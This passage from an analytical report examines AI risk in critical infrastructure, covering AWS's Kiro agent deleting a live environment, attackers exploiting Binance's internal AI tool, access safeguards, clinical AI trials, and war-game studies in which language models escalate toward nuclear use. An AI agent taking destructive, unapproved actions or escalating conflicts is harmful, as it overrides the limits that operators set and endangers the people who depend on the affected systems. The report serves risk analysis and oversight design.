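Lee, at Dragos, thinks companies are moving AI into the control loop faster than they can manage the risk. For years they used machine learning for forecasting and similar support, while people stayed in direct control. Now boards and investors are pressing for AI that makes decisions, which leaves less time for testing. Lee suspects companies would be less eager to adopt many of these products if they weren't called AI.

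Lee worries in particular that a supplier might go bankrupt or be bought, leaving a plant without a system it depends on, and that engineers may be unable to find out why something broke. Many companies already monitor their OT networks poorly, and an AI controller adds another possible cause to every investigation. If a turbine trips, engineers would have to consider the turbine, the sensor, the network, an attacker and the model. A plant that can't identify the cause has to either stay shut or restart with the fault still there. Dragos sells OT monitoring, so it would profit if companies took Lee's advice, but his reasoning doesn't depend on their buying its product.

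David Mussington, a former head of infrastructure security at CISA, warns that delaying AI adoption carries its own risks, as summarised in SC Media's *The deferral trap*. He argues that organisations that postpone AI usually compare its risks with a present they assume is stable, but attackers are already inside some infrastructure networks and are improving their own tools. An organisation that waits falls behind them, fails to build up staff who can recognise a bad AI output, and has less say in the standards that others are writing. Mussington recommends "governed adoption", with human judgement before any important output takes effect, a traceable source for each claim, control over sensitive data, and records that survive a change of system.

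Mussington is mainly concerned with defence and analysis and Lee with control, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to. A utility can use AI to look for weaknesses in its network without letting it run a pump. The Energy Department already uses AI to find vulnerabilities in the grid and model how critical systems depend on each other, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Better attackers make this work more urgent, but they are a poor reason to give AI authority over equipment, because an intruder would then have one more system to take over.

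Mussington's point about expertise is harder to dismiss. A utility with no experience of AI will struggle to judge the AI features that vendors build into its next controller, and it may not be able to avoid them for long. It could gain much of that experience by using AI to search documents and advise on work that is still days away, when engineers have time to find errors. That experience might not prepare them for a system that acts within seconds, so the utility would need simulator trials before using one.

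Nuclear plants are buying AI tools that can search decades of records, partly because their experienced workforce is shrinking. The retiring engineers are also the people most likely to notice a wrong recommendation. A plant that starts using a tool now can have them check its answers and record its mistakes, while one that waits ten years may have to trust the tool more.

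## AI tools with access to live systems: Amazon's cloud and Binance

In control rooms, language models so far mostly look things up and give advice, but software companies let AI agents change live systems while customers are using them. The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, the settings that determine which machines it can reach and what it can change or delete there. Loose permissions contributed to an accident at Amazon in December 2025, and probably to the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

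### The Kiro incident

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. That December, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole set-up in which the program ran. The interruption that followed lasted 13 hours.

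The system was Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. According to Amazon's statement, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the interruption affected only this service in one of AWS's 39 regions. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* places the region in mainland China. Customers there could not check their bills, but nothing suggests that their own websites or data were at risk. An AWS outage two months earlier did far more damage than Kiro did. It lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT and many other services offline, and Amazon blamed it on a bug in ordinary automation software, with no AI agent involved.

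The evidence about Kiro's part is fairly thin, coming mainly from four unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

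Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". These accounts don't show whether the engineer approved the deletion or had let Kiro work without asking.

The employees also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened in another part of the company, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

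After December, AWS made peer review compulsory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Reporters later described outages in Amazon's retail systems after AI-assisted changes, and Amazon introduced approval rules for such changes. These rules are most useful when reviewers have enough time to check each change. If agents let engineers make five times as many changes and reviewers have no extra time, each change gets a fifth as much review time.

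### User error or AI error

Amazon's distinction is hard to maintain, because the incident needed both a permission and a bad decision. If Kiro had not been able to delete the environment, its poor judgement would have done no harm. With the same access, a more careful agent would have left the environment alone. The expected number of such incidents in a year is roughly

$$N \times a \times b$$

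where $N$ is the number of jobs engineers give to agents, $a$ is the share of jobs in which the agent has permission to delete something important, and $b$ is the share of those in which it wrongly does so. Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 jobs a year, with $a$ at 5% and $b$ at one in 1,000. It can expect five incidents. Cutting either $a$ or $b$ to a tenth brings the number down to one every two years. Since no incident happens without both, there is no sensible way to divide the five into user errors and AI errors.

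The company has much more control over $a$, though. It can change a permission in an afternoon, but it can only estimate how often a model will misjudge a situation, and the estimate may be wrong for the next version. To that extent, Amazon was right to look at access first.

Amazon also argued that misconfigured access can cause trouble with any developer tool, with or without AI. This is true, but it understates what changes with an agent. An engineer who types a delete command has at least decided to delete something, whereas an agent chooses the command itself. Its permissions have to be safe for every action it might choose, including ones the engineer would never consider, so permissions that were safe enough for an experienced engineer may be unsafe for that engineer's agent.

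"User error" also suggests one careless person, when the incident is more accurately described as an organisational error that an agent's bad decision turned into an outage. Somebody at AWS gave the engineer that access, the company let its AI tools inherit it, and its systems accepted the change without a second approval. Management was meanwhile encouraging more use of the tools. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, which raises $N$.

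Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the label "user error". If other companies label such cases the same way, the cases will be left out of any count of AI-related failures, and a regulator who relied on that count would underestimate the risk.

### The theft from Binance

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It is not a bank or a payment system that a country depends on, and it promised to repay its customers, so the theft did not become a wider financial crisis. But the attackers got in through staff computers and internal tools like those at banks.

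Most of what outsiders know comes from a report that Binance published on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a detailed summary.

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | Known part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team through a tampered download | The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool |
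| September | Posed as an employer and got a second engineer to run malicious code as an interview exercise | None |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer to take over those of two wallet engineers, including the one infected in June | Binance's internal AI tool helped them to do it |
| 29 October | Used credentials from one wallet engineer's computer to get into the system that authorises transfers | None |

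In June, Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallet team. The title of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, overstates the role of vibe coding in the theft. Vibe coding means having AI write software from a plain description. The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the attackers had tampered with Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing other software. They still needed the fake job interview three months later to get back in.

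AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took more than 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to others, including bitcoin. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop every transfer. The company had to develop new procedures during the attack to cancel the attackers' authorisations, and the last transfer left nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

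The attackers got into a service that was allowed to submit withdrawals. They do not seem to have stolen the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers, and Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October says the company had found no evidence of a leak. The keys could stay secret because the service had permission to have them used.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. North Korea denied it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

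### What the AI tool made possible

According to Binance's report, the tool played a part in one step of the attack, the spread from one engineer's computer to two others. The report does not explain what the tool was for, what it could reach or how the attackers misused it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report, adds that Binance called its findings preliminary, was withholding some technical details to prevent copycat attacks, and planned an independent review.

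This leaves at least two possibilities. The tool may have given the attackers access to the wallet engineers' computers that they could not have got from the second engineer's account alone. Or it may have had no special access and only saved the attackers time, perhaps by helping them find the right colleagues or send those colleagues something they would trust. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the first possibility slightly better, though any company would probably rebuild a tool that intruders had used.

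Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new thing about the attack was the victim's own AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the tampered download, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission", and says that "none of it required a model". He argues that people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models but have rarely asked what hackers can do with the AI their victims have installed.

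On the evidence so far, Segal is mostly right. Fake job interviews are a well-known trick, and the credentials would have worked just as well in 2016. Binance said the attackers' social engineering was more advanced than anything seen before and that their way of authorising transfers was also advanced, but after losing $6.3 billion it has an obvious reason to stress the attackers' skill.

Segal's view has two weak points. First, the attackers may also have used AI of their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean groups use AI to research targets and deceive people. Nobody has shown that they did so at Binance, but using AI to create a convincing fake recruiter would leave little trace. Second, Segal had no inside knowledge of the case, and his company sells software that looks for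 suspicious activity in video calls.

The other is that a new step may not be important. The attackers controlled the second engineer's computer for weeks, from September to 20 October, before they reached the wallet engineers. They may have been stuck until they found the AI tool, but they may equally have been waiting or studying the company. Until the independent review comes out, it is impossible to tell whether the theft would have failed without the tool or happened a few days later.

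Segal's practical advice has little to do with AI. He recommends running unfamiliar code on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and deleting it afterwards. He also points out that an employee who runs malicious code during a secret job interview has a strong reason not to report it, and suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such an incident.

### Which safeguards would have helped

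Both companies tightened access afterwards. Several standard precautions might have prevented or limited the damage, but they don't work equally well against accidents and theft.

The oldest is **least privilege**, the rule that a user or program should have only the access its current task needs. It would very likely have prevented the Kiro incident. An agent sent to fix a problem in Cost Explorer needs to read logs and edit some code, and an engineer can handle the rare deletion. At Binance, narrower access for the AI tool might have kept the attackers from reaching the wallet engineers, if they used the tool's access to do so. Narrowing the credentials on the first wallet engineer's computer would probably have been more reliable, because the attackers needed a way to get their program into the wallet system however they had reached that computer. If those credentials had expired after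 an hour, the attackers could not have used an old copy, but they could still have waited on the computer for its owner to request new ones.

Companies neglect least privilege because it takes time. Engineers have to request access they turn out to need, often during an outage, and granting too much access once is easier than answering requests every day. An agent may make this worse by being denied access more often than a person would be, which tempts its user to switch the limits off.

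**Separate credentials** give an agent its own account instead of its user's. This lets a company set narrower permissions for the agent. It also lets investigators tell the agent's actions from a person's, according to guidance from CISA and its partners. A separate account would not have protected Cost Explorer if AWS had given it the engineer's full permissions. But someone would have had to choose to let an agent delete a live environment, instead of letting it inherit that ability unnoticed.

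A separate account can also create a new danger. If a shared tool has more access than some of the people who use it, anyone who takes over one of their computers can borrow the tool's access. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy". The remedy is to let the agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do:

$$P_{\text{task}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

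Here $P_{\text{user}}$ is the set of actions open to the person, $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the set open to the agent, and the symbol between them means the actions in both. At AWS, the agent's own limits would have blocked the deletion, even though the engineer could have carried it out. At Binance, the second engineer's limits would have applied, so the tool could not have opened a colleague's computer unless that engineer could. The rule would not have helped if the attackers used the tool only to gather information or gain a colleague's trust.

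A second approval, the measure AWS chose, would probably have stopped Kiro from deleting a live system, since a reviewer who saw the plan would likely have asked why. It would have been less dependable against the thieves, who controlled both wallet engineers' computers by 29 October and might have requested a change from one and approved it from the other. To prevent that, the approval would have had to come from a separate device, such as a physical security key that someone has to touch.

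**Staged rollout** is the precaution CrowdStrike adopted after its faulty 2024 update. The Kiro incident stayed within one region, which already limited the damage. Staging might have reduced it further, because engineers would have seen the failure if Kiro had deleted and rebuilt a small part of the service first. Staging doesn't protect against theft, because a thief has no reason to start small. The nearest equivalent for money is an hourly cap on outgoing transfers. With a cap of $100 million an hour (an invented figure), the attackers would have got away with about $400 million in the four hours they had, around 6% of what they took. The cap works only if a separate system enforces it, because attackers who control the wallet system could otherwise raise it.

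**Rollback** means returning to the last version that worked. Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours, so AWS evidently had no quick way to restore it. Deletion is the worst case because it can remove the version engineers would return to, so they need a copy that the agent cannot touch. With such a copy ready to run, the interruption might have lasted minutes. Binance could not roll back because a cryptocurrency transfer is final once the network has confirmed it, and the company depended on partners to freeze what they could. The next best safeguard would have been a tested procedure for cancelling authorisations, which could have cut short the nearly four hours of transfers.

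Most systems in this report's other cases are closer to Binance in this respect. An operator can restore a pump controller's settings but can't take back untreated water that has already reached people's homes. When an action can't be undone, the operator has to rely on permissions, approvals and caps that apply before it happens.

### Treating models as insiders

The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026) reports the Microsoft chief executive's argument that an advanced model is like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. The argument applies to both cases here, since Kiro made a mistake and attackers compromised Binance's tool. Companies already manage both risks in trusted employees with controls such as limited access,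 records of what they do, and a second signature for dangerous actions.

The main advantage of this view is that a company doesn't need to decide whether its model is reliable. Banks count the money their cashiers handle without assuming that the cashiers are thieves. An AWS manager who had thought of Kiro as a new employee with no track record probably wouldn't have let it delete a live system unsupervised in its first months.

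The comparison with employees has limits, because agents can't be relied on to respond to the threat of losing a job or going to prison. A thousand copies of one model may also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas employees make different mistakes from one another. Agents can also copy one another's bad methods, as happened in the swarm experiments. Controls designed for individual staff therefore need a limit on what all the copies can do together. Without one, a company that lets each of 1,000 agents restart one server a day also lets them restart 1,000 servers at once.

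Being able to stop an agent also gives only limited protection. At Binance, somebody would have had to notice the tool's unusual activity on 20 October, but in the published accounts the first alert during the final attack came from the large transfers on 29 October. Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can make matters worse. If an engineer had halted Kiro after it deleted the environment but before it built the new one, Cost Explorer would have stayed down until somebody finished the rebuild by hand. An agent that works on an essential service should build and test the replacement first, move users across, and delete the old version last, so that a person can stop it at any point and still have a working system.

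## The same capability with different results: evidence from health care

Most of the evidence in the earlier cases comes from incidents, interviews and company reports, which rarely show whether a result came from the model's capability or from how people used it. The evidence is better in health care, a form of critical infrastructure in which clinicians treat patients one at a time. Researchers can therefore give an AI tool to some people and not others, and compare the results. These trials suggest that a capable model can help its users a great deal or not at all, depending on who they are and how they work with it.

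### Diagnosing simulated patients

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a program that guides a language model through the steps of a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. It also reports that on a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

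*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of an earlier version of the study. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI system can then ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the real patient never had the requested test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the line of investigation was wrong. Another model marks the final diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

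MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 79% on its own and ordered tests costing an estimated $7,850 per case. Inside MAI-DxO, the same model scored 80% for about $2,400. The software around a model can therefore substantially change its results before any patient or doctor is involved.

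The comparison with physicians is less fair than it looks. The physicians in the 2025 version were all generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Neither version tested a team of specialists. The 2025 physicians also had to work without reference books. The new version allowed references, which helped, but a large gap remained.

Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Every patient in the 2025 cases was ill, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in a healthy person. Test results arrived immediately, and nobody treated the patients or checked whether they recovered.

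The gatekeeper also gives unusually reliable answers. In one of the 2025 cases, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about it, the simulated patient admitted it, and the system reached the correct diagnosis for $795. A real patient might have denied it or been too confused to answer.

Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to real conditions by using the records of actual emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At triage, when staff decide how urgent a case is, an OpenAI model gave an exact or very close diagnosis for 67% of 76 patients, compared with 55% for physicians, a difference of nine patients. Hospital staff had already questioned these patients and recorded what seemed important, so the model did not have to gather the information itself.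 Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, but has not said when it will start.

### Members of the public using chatbots

When researchers at Oxford tested chatbots with the public, getting information from patients was a serious problem. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them written scenarios, from a set of ten, in which they had to imagine being ill. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

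The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
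| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better on either question than those who used their own sources. The models had the knowledge to answer correctly, but most of it did not reach participants in the conversation. Many participants left out important symptoms, as patients often do when they don't know which ones matter. The models sometimes misinterpreted what participants wrote, or gave different advice for slightly different descriptions of the same problem. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, and one was told to rest in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care. Even when a model named the right condition, it often named wrong ones too, and participants could not tell which to believe.

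A chain of three steps shows why a better model may not help much. The user has to describe the problem fully, the model has to recognise it, and the user has to pick out the right answer from the reply. The chance that all three go well is

$$P = P_{\text{describe}} \times P_{\text{recognise}} \times P_{\text{choose}}$$

Suppose these are 70%, 95% and 52%. The first and last figures are invented. Their product is about 35%, close to the best result in the study. A perfect model would raise the product only to 36%. Keeping the same model but raising the user's two steps, the first and last, to 85% each would raise it to 69%.

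All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. A newer model may ask more follow-up questions, which would help people describe their symptoms. Bean and colleagues' more lasting result is that simulated patients, played by language models, failed to predict how real people would do. MAI-DxO's scores also depend on a simulated patient, although that one answers from a detailed file.

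Medical knowledge seems to help people use a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, found that those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the others. The cases and tasks differed from those in the Oxford trial, so comparing the two can't show how much of the difference in results is due to medical training. But medical students probably know which details to enter and can recognise an answer that doesn't fit.

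### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi and had been trying software to support its clinicians for years. Its first system used fixed decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of patients. An early assistant based on a language model brought some improvement, but Penda concluded that the next version had to step in at the right moments without wearing staff out with alerts.

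*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, examined that version, called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. AI Consult checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible serious mistake, which the clinician has to look at before going on, but the clinician still decides what to do. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians saw the signals, while for others the tool ran in the background with its signals hidden.

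Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in around a third of visits and a treatment error in around half. The reviewers counted any inadequate decision as an error, so most of these mistakes were probably not dangerous.

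In the same study, clinicians resolved more of the tool's warnings after Penda put more effort into getting staff to use it. At first, clinicians who could see the warnings finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues to explain the tool, tracked how each clinician responded to warnings, and followed up with those who ignored them. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed near 40% in the other group. Clinicians also began to make fewer mistakes before the tool had warned them.

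This is the clearest example in health care of one tool giving different results in the same workplace. Because the comparison group barely changed, a general improvement at the clinics can't explain the drop. Some of the drop may still be due to practice, since Penda did not randomly choose who got the extra support. The count of red warnings also depends on the tool's own ratings, and a clinician could clear a warning by writing better notes without treating the patient any differently.

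### Whether patients recovered

Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but this is hard to show. When Penda contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later Kenyan trial used patients' health as its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, covered 16 clinics, where researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without help from a language model. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

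Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. For a clinic with a 2% failure rate, that range is equivalent to between nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients and about two more. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw result, which is another reason to treat the 23% estimate with caution. The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone and concluded that any benefit is "probably modest".

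The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so there are few failures to prevent. If a tool cut failures from 2.0% to 1.7%, that would be a 15% reduction, about as large as AI Consult's reduction in errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group, and this one had fewer than 5,000.

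The results from Penda and the later trial are therefore compatible. AI Consult improved clinicians' documented decisions, but nobody yet knows whether such improvements keep many patients from getting worse.

### Utah's staged release

In the Kenyan studies a clinician made every decision, whereas Utah is testing how far a company can remove the clinician. On 5 October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The patient sends photographs of their face and answers set questions, and the system picks from a list of approved treatments. It can prescribe only creams and similar products, and doesn't treat severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*,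 2026).

Supervision loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample weekly.

Utah had already allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by AI. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The state's Medical Board objected to letting an AI system authorise renewals independently. Officials defended the safeguards in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) but promised to involve the board more in future pilots, and Nolla did work with the board before launching. Outside the board, Bressman (2026) called the state's approach a "flawed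 regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

Utah runs the pilots under a regulatory sandbox, which lets a state suspend some of its own rules for a limited test. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can't suspend federal rules this way. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration, and whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe at all.

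### What the reviews can detect

Whether 100 or 600 patients are enough depends on how rare the errors are. If the system makes an error in a share $q$ of prescriptions, and a reviewer recognises a share $s$ of those errors, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ prescriptions is

$$1-(1-qs)^n$$

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error ($s = 1$). The size of Nolla's weekly sample has not been published, so the last column uses an invented figure of 20.

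| True error rate | Found in first 100 | Found in first 600 | Found in one week's sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.8% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 45% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6% | 0.2% |

The reviewers will almost certainly detect a system that gets 1 in 20 prescriptions wrong during the first stage, and one that gets 1 in 100 wrong by the end of the second. But an error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has about a 55% chance of going unnoticed in both stages. If the reviewers find no errors in $n$ patients, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly $3/n$, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.5% after 600.

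These limits seem reasonable for acne creams, because the wrong cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, and the patient can stop using it. But the reviews are least likely to find rare, serious mistakes, such as reassuring somebody whose spot is an early skin cancer.

A very high rate of agreement could also be a warning sign. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At a 4% disagreement rate, the chance that they would agree on all of the first 100 patients is under 2%. A physician who approves all 100 may have seen an unusually good run or may have stopped checking closely, since automation bias affects doctors as well as grid operators. To tell the difference, some reviewers could choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, because two dermatologists may reasonably prefer different creams.

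The weekly sample is meant instead to detect when a system that used to work gets worse. Suppose a new version of the model raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, and physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and investigate whenever they find two or more errors. At the old rate, they would have a false alarm about once a year. At the new rate, they would take nearly four weeks on average to start investigating, and a system issuing 500 prescriptions a week would make almost 100 errors in that time.

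Doctronic's 10% sample is better suited to growth than a fixed sample of 20, which covers 4% of 500 prescriptions but only 0.4% of 5,000. Even with a 10% sample, an average of nine errors go unchecked before reviewers find the first. Either company could use its reviewers better by having them check every prescription for a while after each model update, because 600 good decisions by the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

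### Applying the results to power and water

A power company cannot predict from a model's test score what its staff will achieve with the model. A technician who asks about a noisy pump but forgets to mention that somebody closed a valve that morning has the same problem as the participants in the Oxford study. The company needs to test the assistant with its own technicians, including inexperienced ones. It should also expect to pay for training and follow-up after buying the tool, since the Penda clinicians who saw warnings at first left as many unresolved as colleagues who never saw them.

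Staged release is harder to copy because the acceptable error rate is far lower. A grid assistant that makes 200 recommendations a day would pass 600 in three days. Even if none of those were unsafe, the true rate could still be 0.5%, or about one unsafe recommendation a day. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 were unsafe, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 in a row without finding an error, which would take over four years. Most of those recommendations would also come from ordinary days, so they would be weak evidence of how the assistant performs in an emergency. A utility would have to stage its release by type of situation as well as by number of recommendations, and use a simulator for rare situations.

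Failures that spread cause a further difficulty. One patient's bad prescription does not make the next patient ill, so each patient adds almost a full observation. When observations come in related groups of size $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ between members of a group, $n$ of them carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the later Kenyan trial, each clinical officer saw about 94 patients. If outcomes for patients of the same officer had a correlation of 0.01 (an invented figure), the 9,691 patients would be worth about 5,000 independent ones. Substations on one grid can have a much higher correlation, because an overload at one shifts power to the others. At a correlation of one, a thousand substations on the same grid count as a single observation. A researcher also can't give the assistant to half the substations and treat the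 rest as an unaffected comparison group, since a mistake in one half could black out both.

Small water systems are more promising because many of them share no pipes. Researchers could offer the same assistant to 200 of them and randomly choose half for the kind of follow-up that Penda gave its clinicians. Real accidents would be too rare to compare, so the researchers could count how many planted bad recommendations each group rejects. The utilities would still share a model, and researchers would learn little from such a trial about what happens if the model fails at all of them on the same day.

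## AI in military command and nuclear decisions

Nobody can test AI's effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons through repeated real-world trials. No country has used these weapons in war since 1945, and a single wrong decision could kill millions of people. The limited evidence comes from simulations, official promises, and a legal dispute over how the American armed forces may use AI.

Armed forces can use AI to sort intelligence, advise commanders, or control weapons. A sorting tool searches thousands of satellite images and intercepted messages for the ones an analyst should see. An advisory system suggests what to do and predicts how the enemy will respond. A system that controls weapons selects targets or fires without a person's approval.

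War on the Rocks, a national security website, reports that the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. Almost nobody argues for letting AI launch nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that over the next decade AI will be built into the sensors, computers and communications behind nuclear forces, and will do more to support leaders' decisions.

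### How a human decision can go wrong

A president who keeps the sole power to launch nuclear weapons still depends on other people and machines for information. Suppose an AI tool condenses 10,000 reports into one page and leaves out a notice that a rival is about to hold a military exercise. The rival's troop movements then look like preparations for war, and the president doesn't know to ask about the notice.

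An AI tool can also make weak evidence look strong by repeating it. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way on a given day is one in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. All these figures are invented. Each independent warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990, so after two warnings the odds are

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 990 \times 990 \approx 9.8$$

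Suppose one warning puts the probability of an attack at about 1%, and a second, independent warning raises it to about 91%. If an AI tool wrote both reports from the same faulty sensor reading, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 1%. A president who didn't know that the reports shared a source would still think the probability was about 91%.

AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide on a nuclear response. If missiles would land in 25 minutes and staff need 15 to assess a warning, the president has ten minutes to decide. An AI tool that cut the assessment to five minutes would leave 20, and the extra time could be used to check for a false alarm. Many of the experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also see possible benefits to stability. But if each side expects the other to decide faster, both may plan to respond sooner and lose the time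 saved.

Misplaced trust in AI is harder to correct in military and nuclear command than in a control room, where automation bias is already a problem. A grid operator can compare an AI assistant's advice with what happened next. Military users may come to trust an AI adviser after years of good summaries of routine intelligence, but those summaries are little evidence of how it would perform in the first hour of a nuclear crisis.

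### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested language models in war games and found that most escalated, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. The models tended to start arms races with each other and in rare cases chose to use nuclear weapons. Their sudden escalations were hard to predict. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

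These studies mostly used single decisions or simple rules. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, used longer games in which a model could build a reputation and exploit it. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

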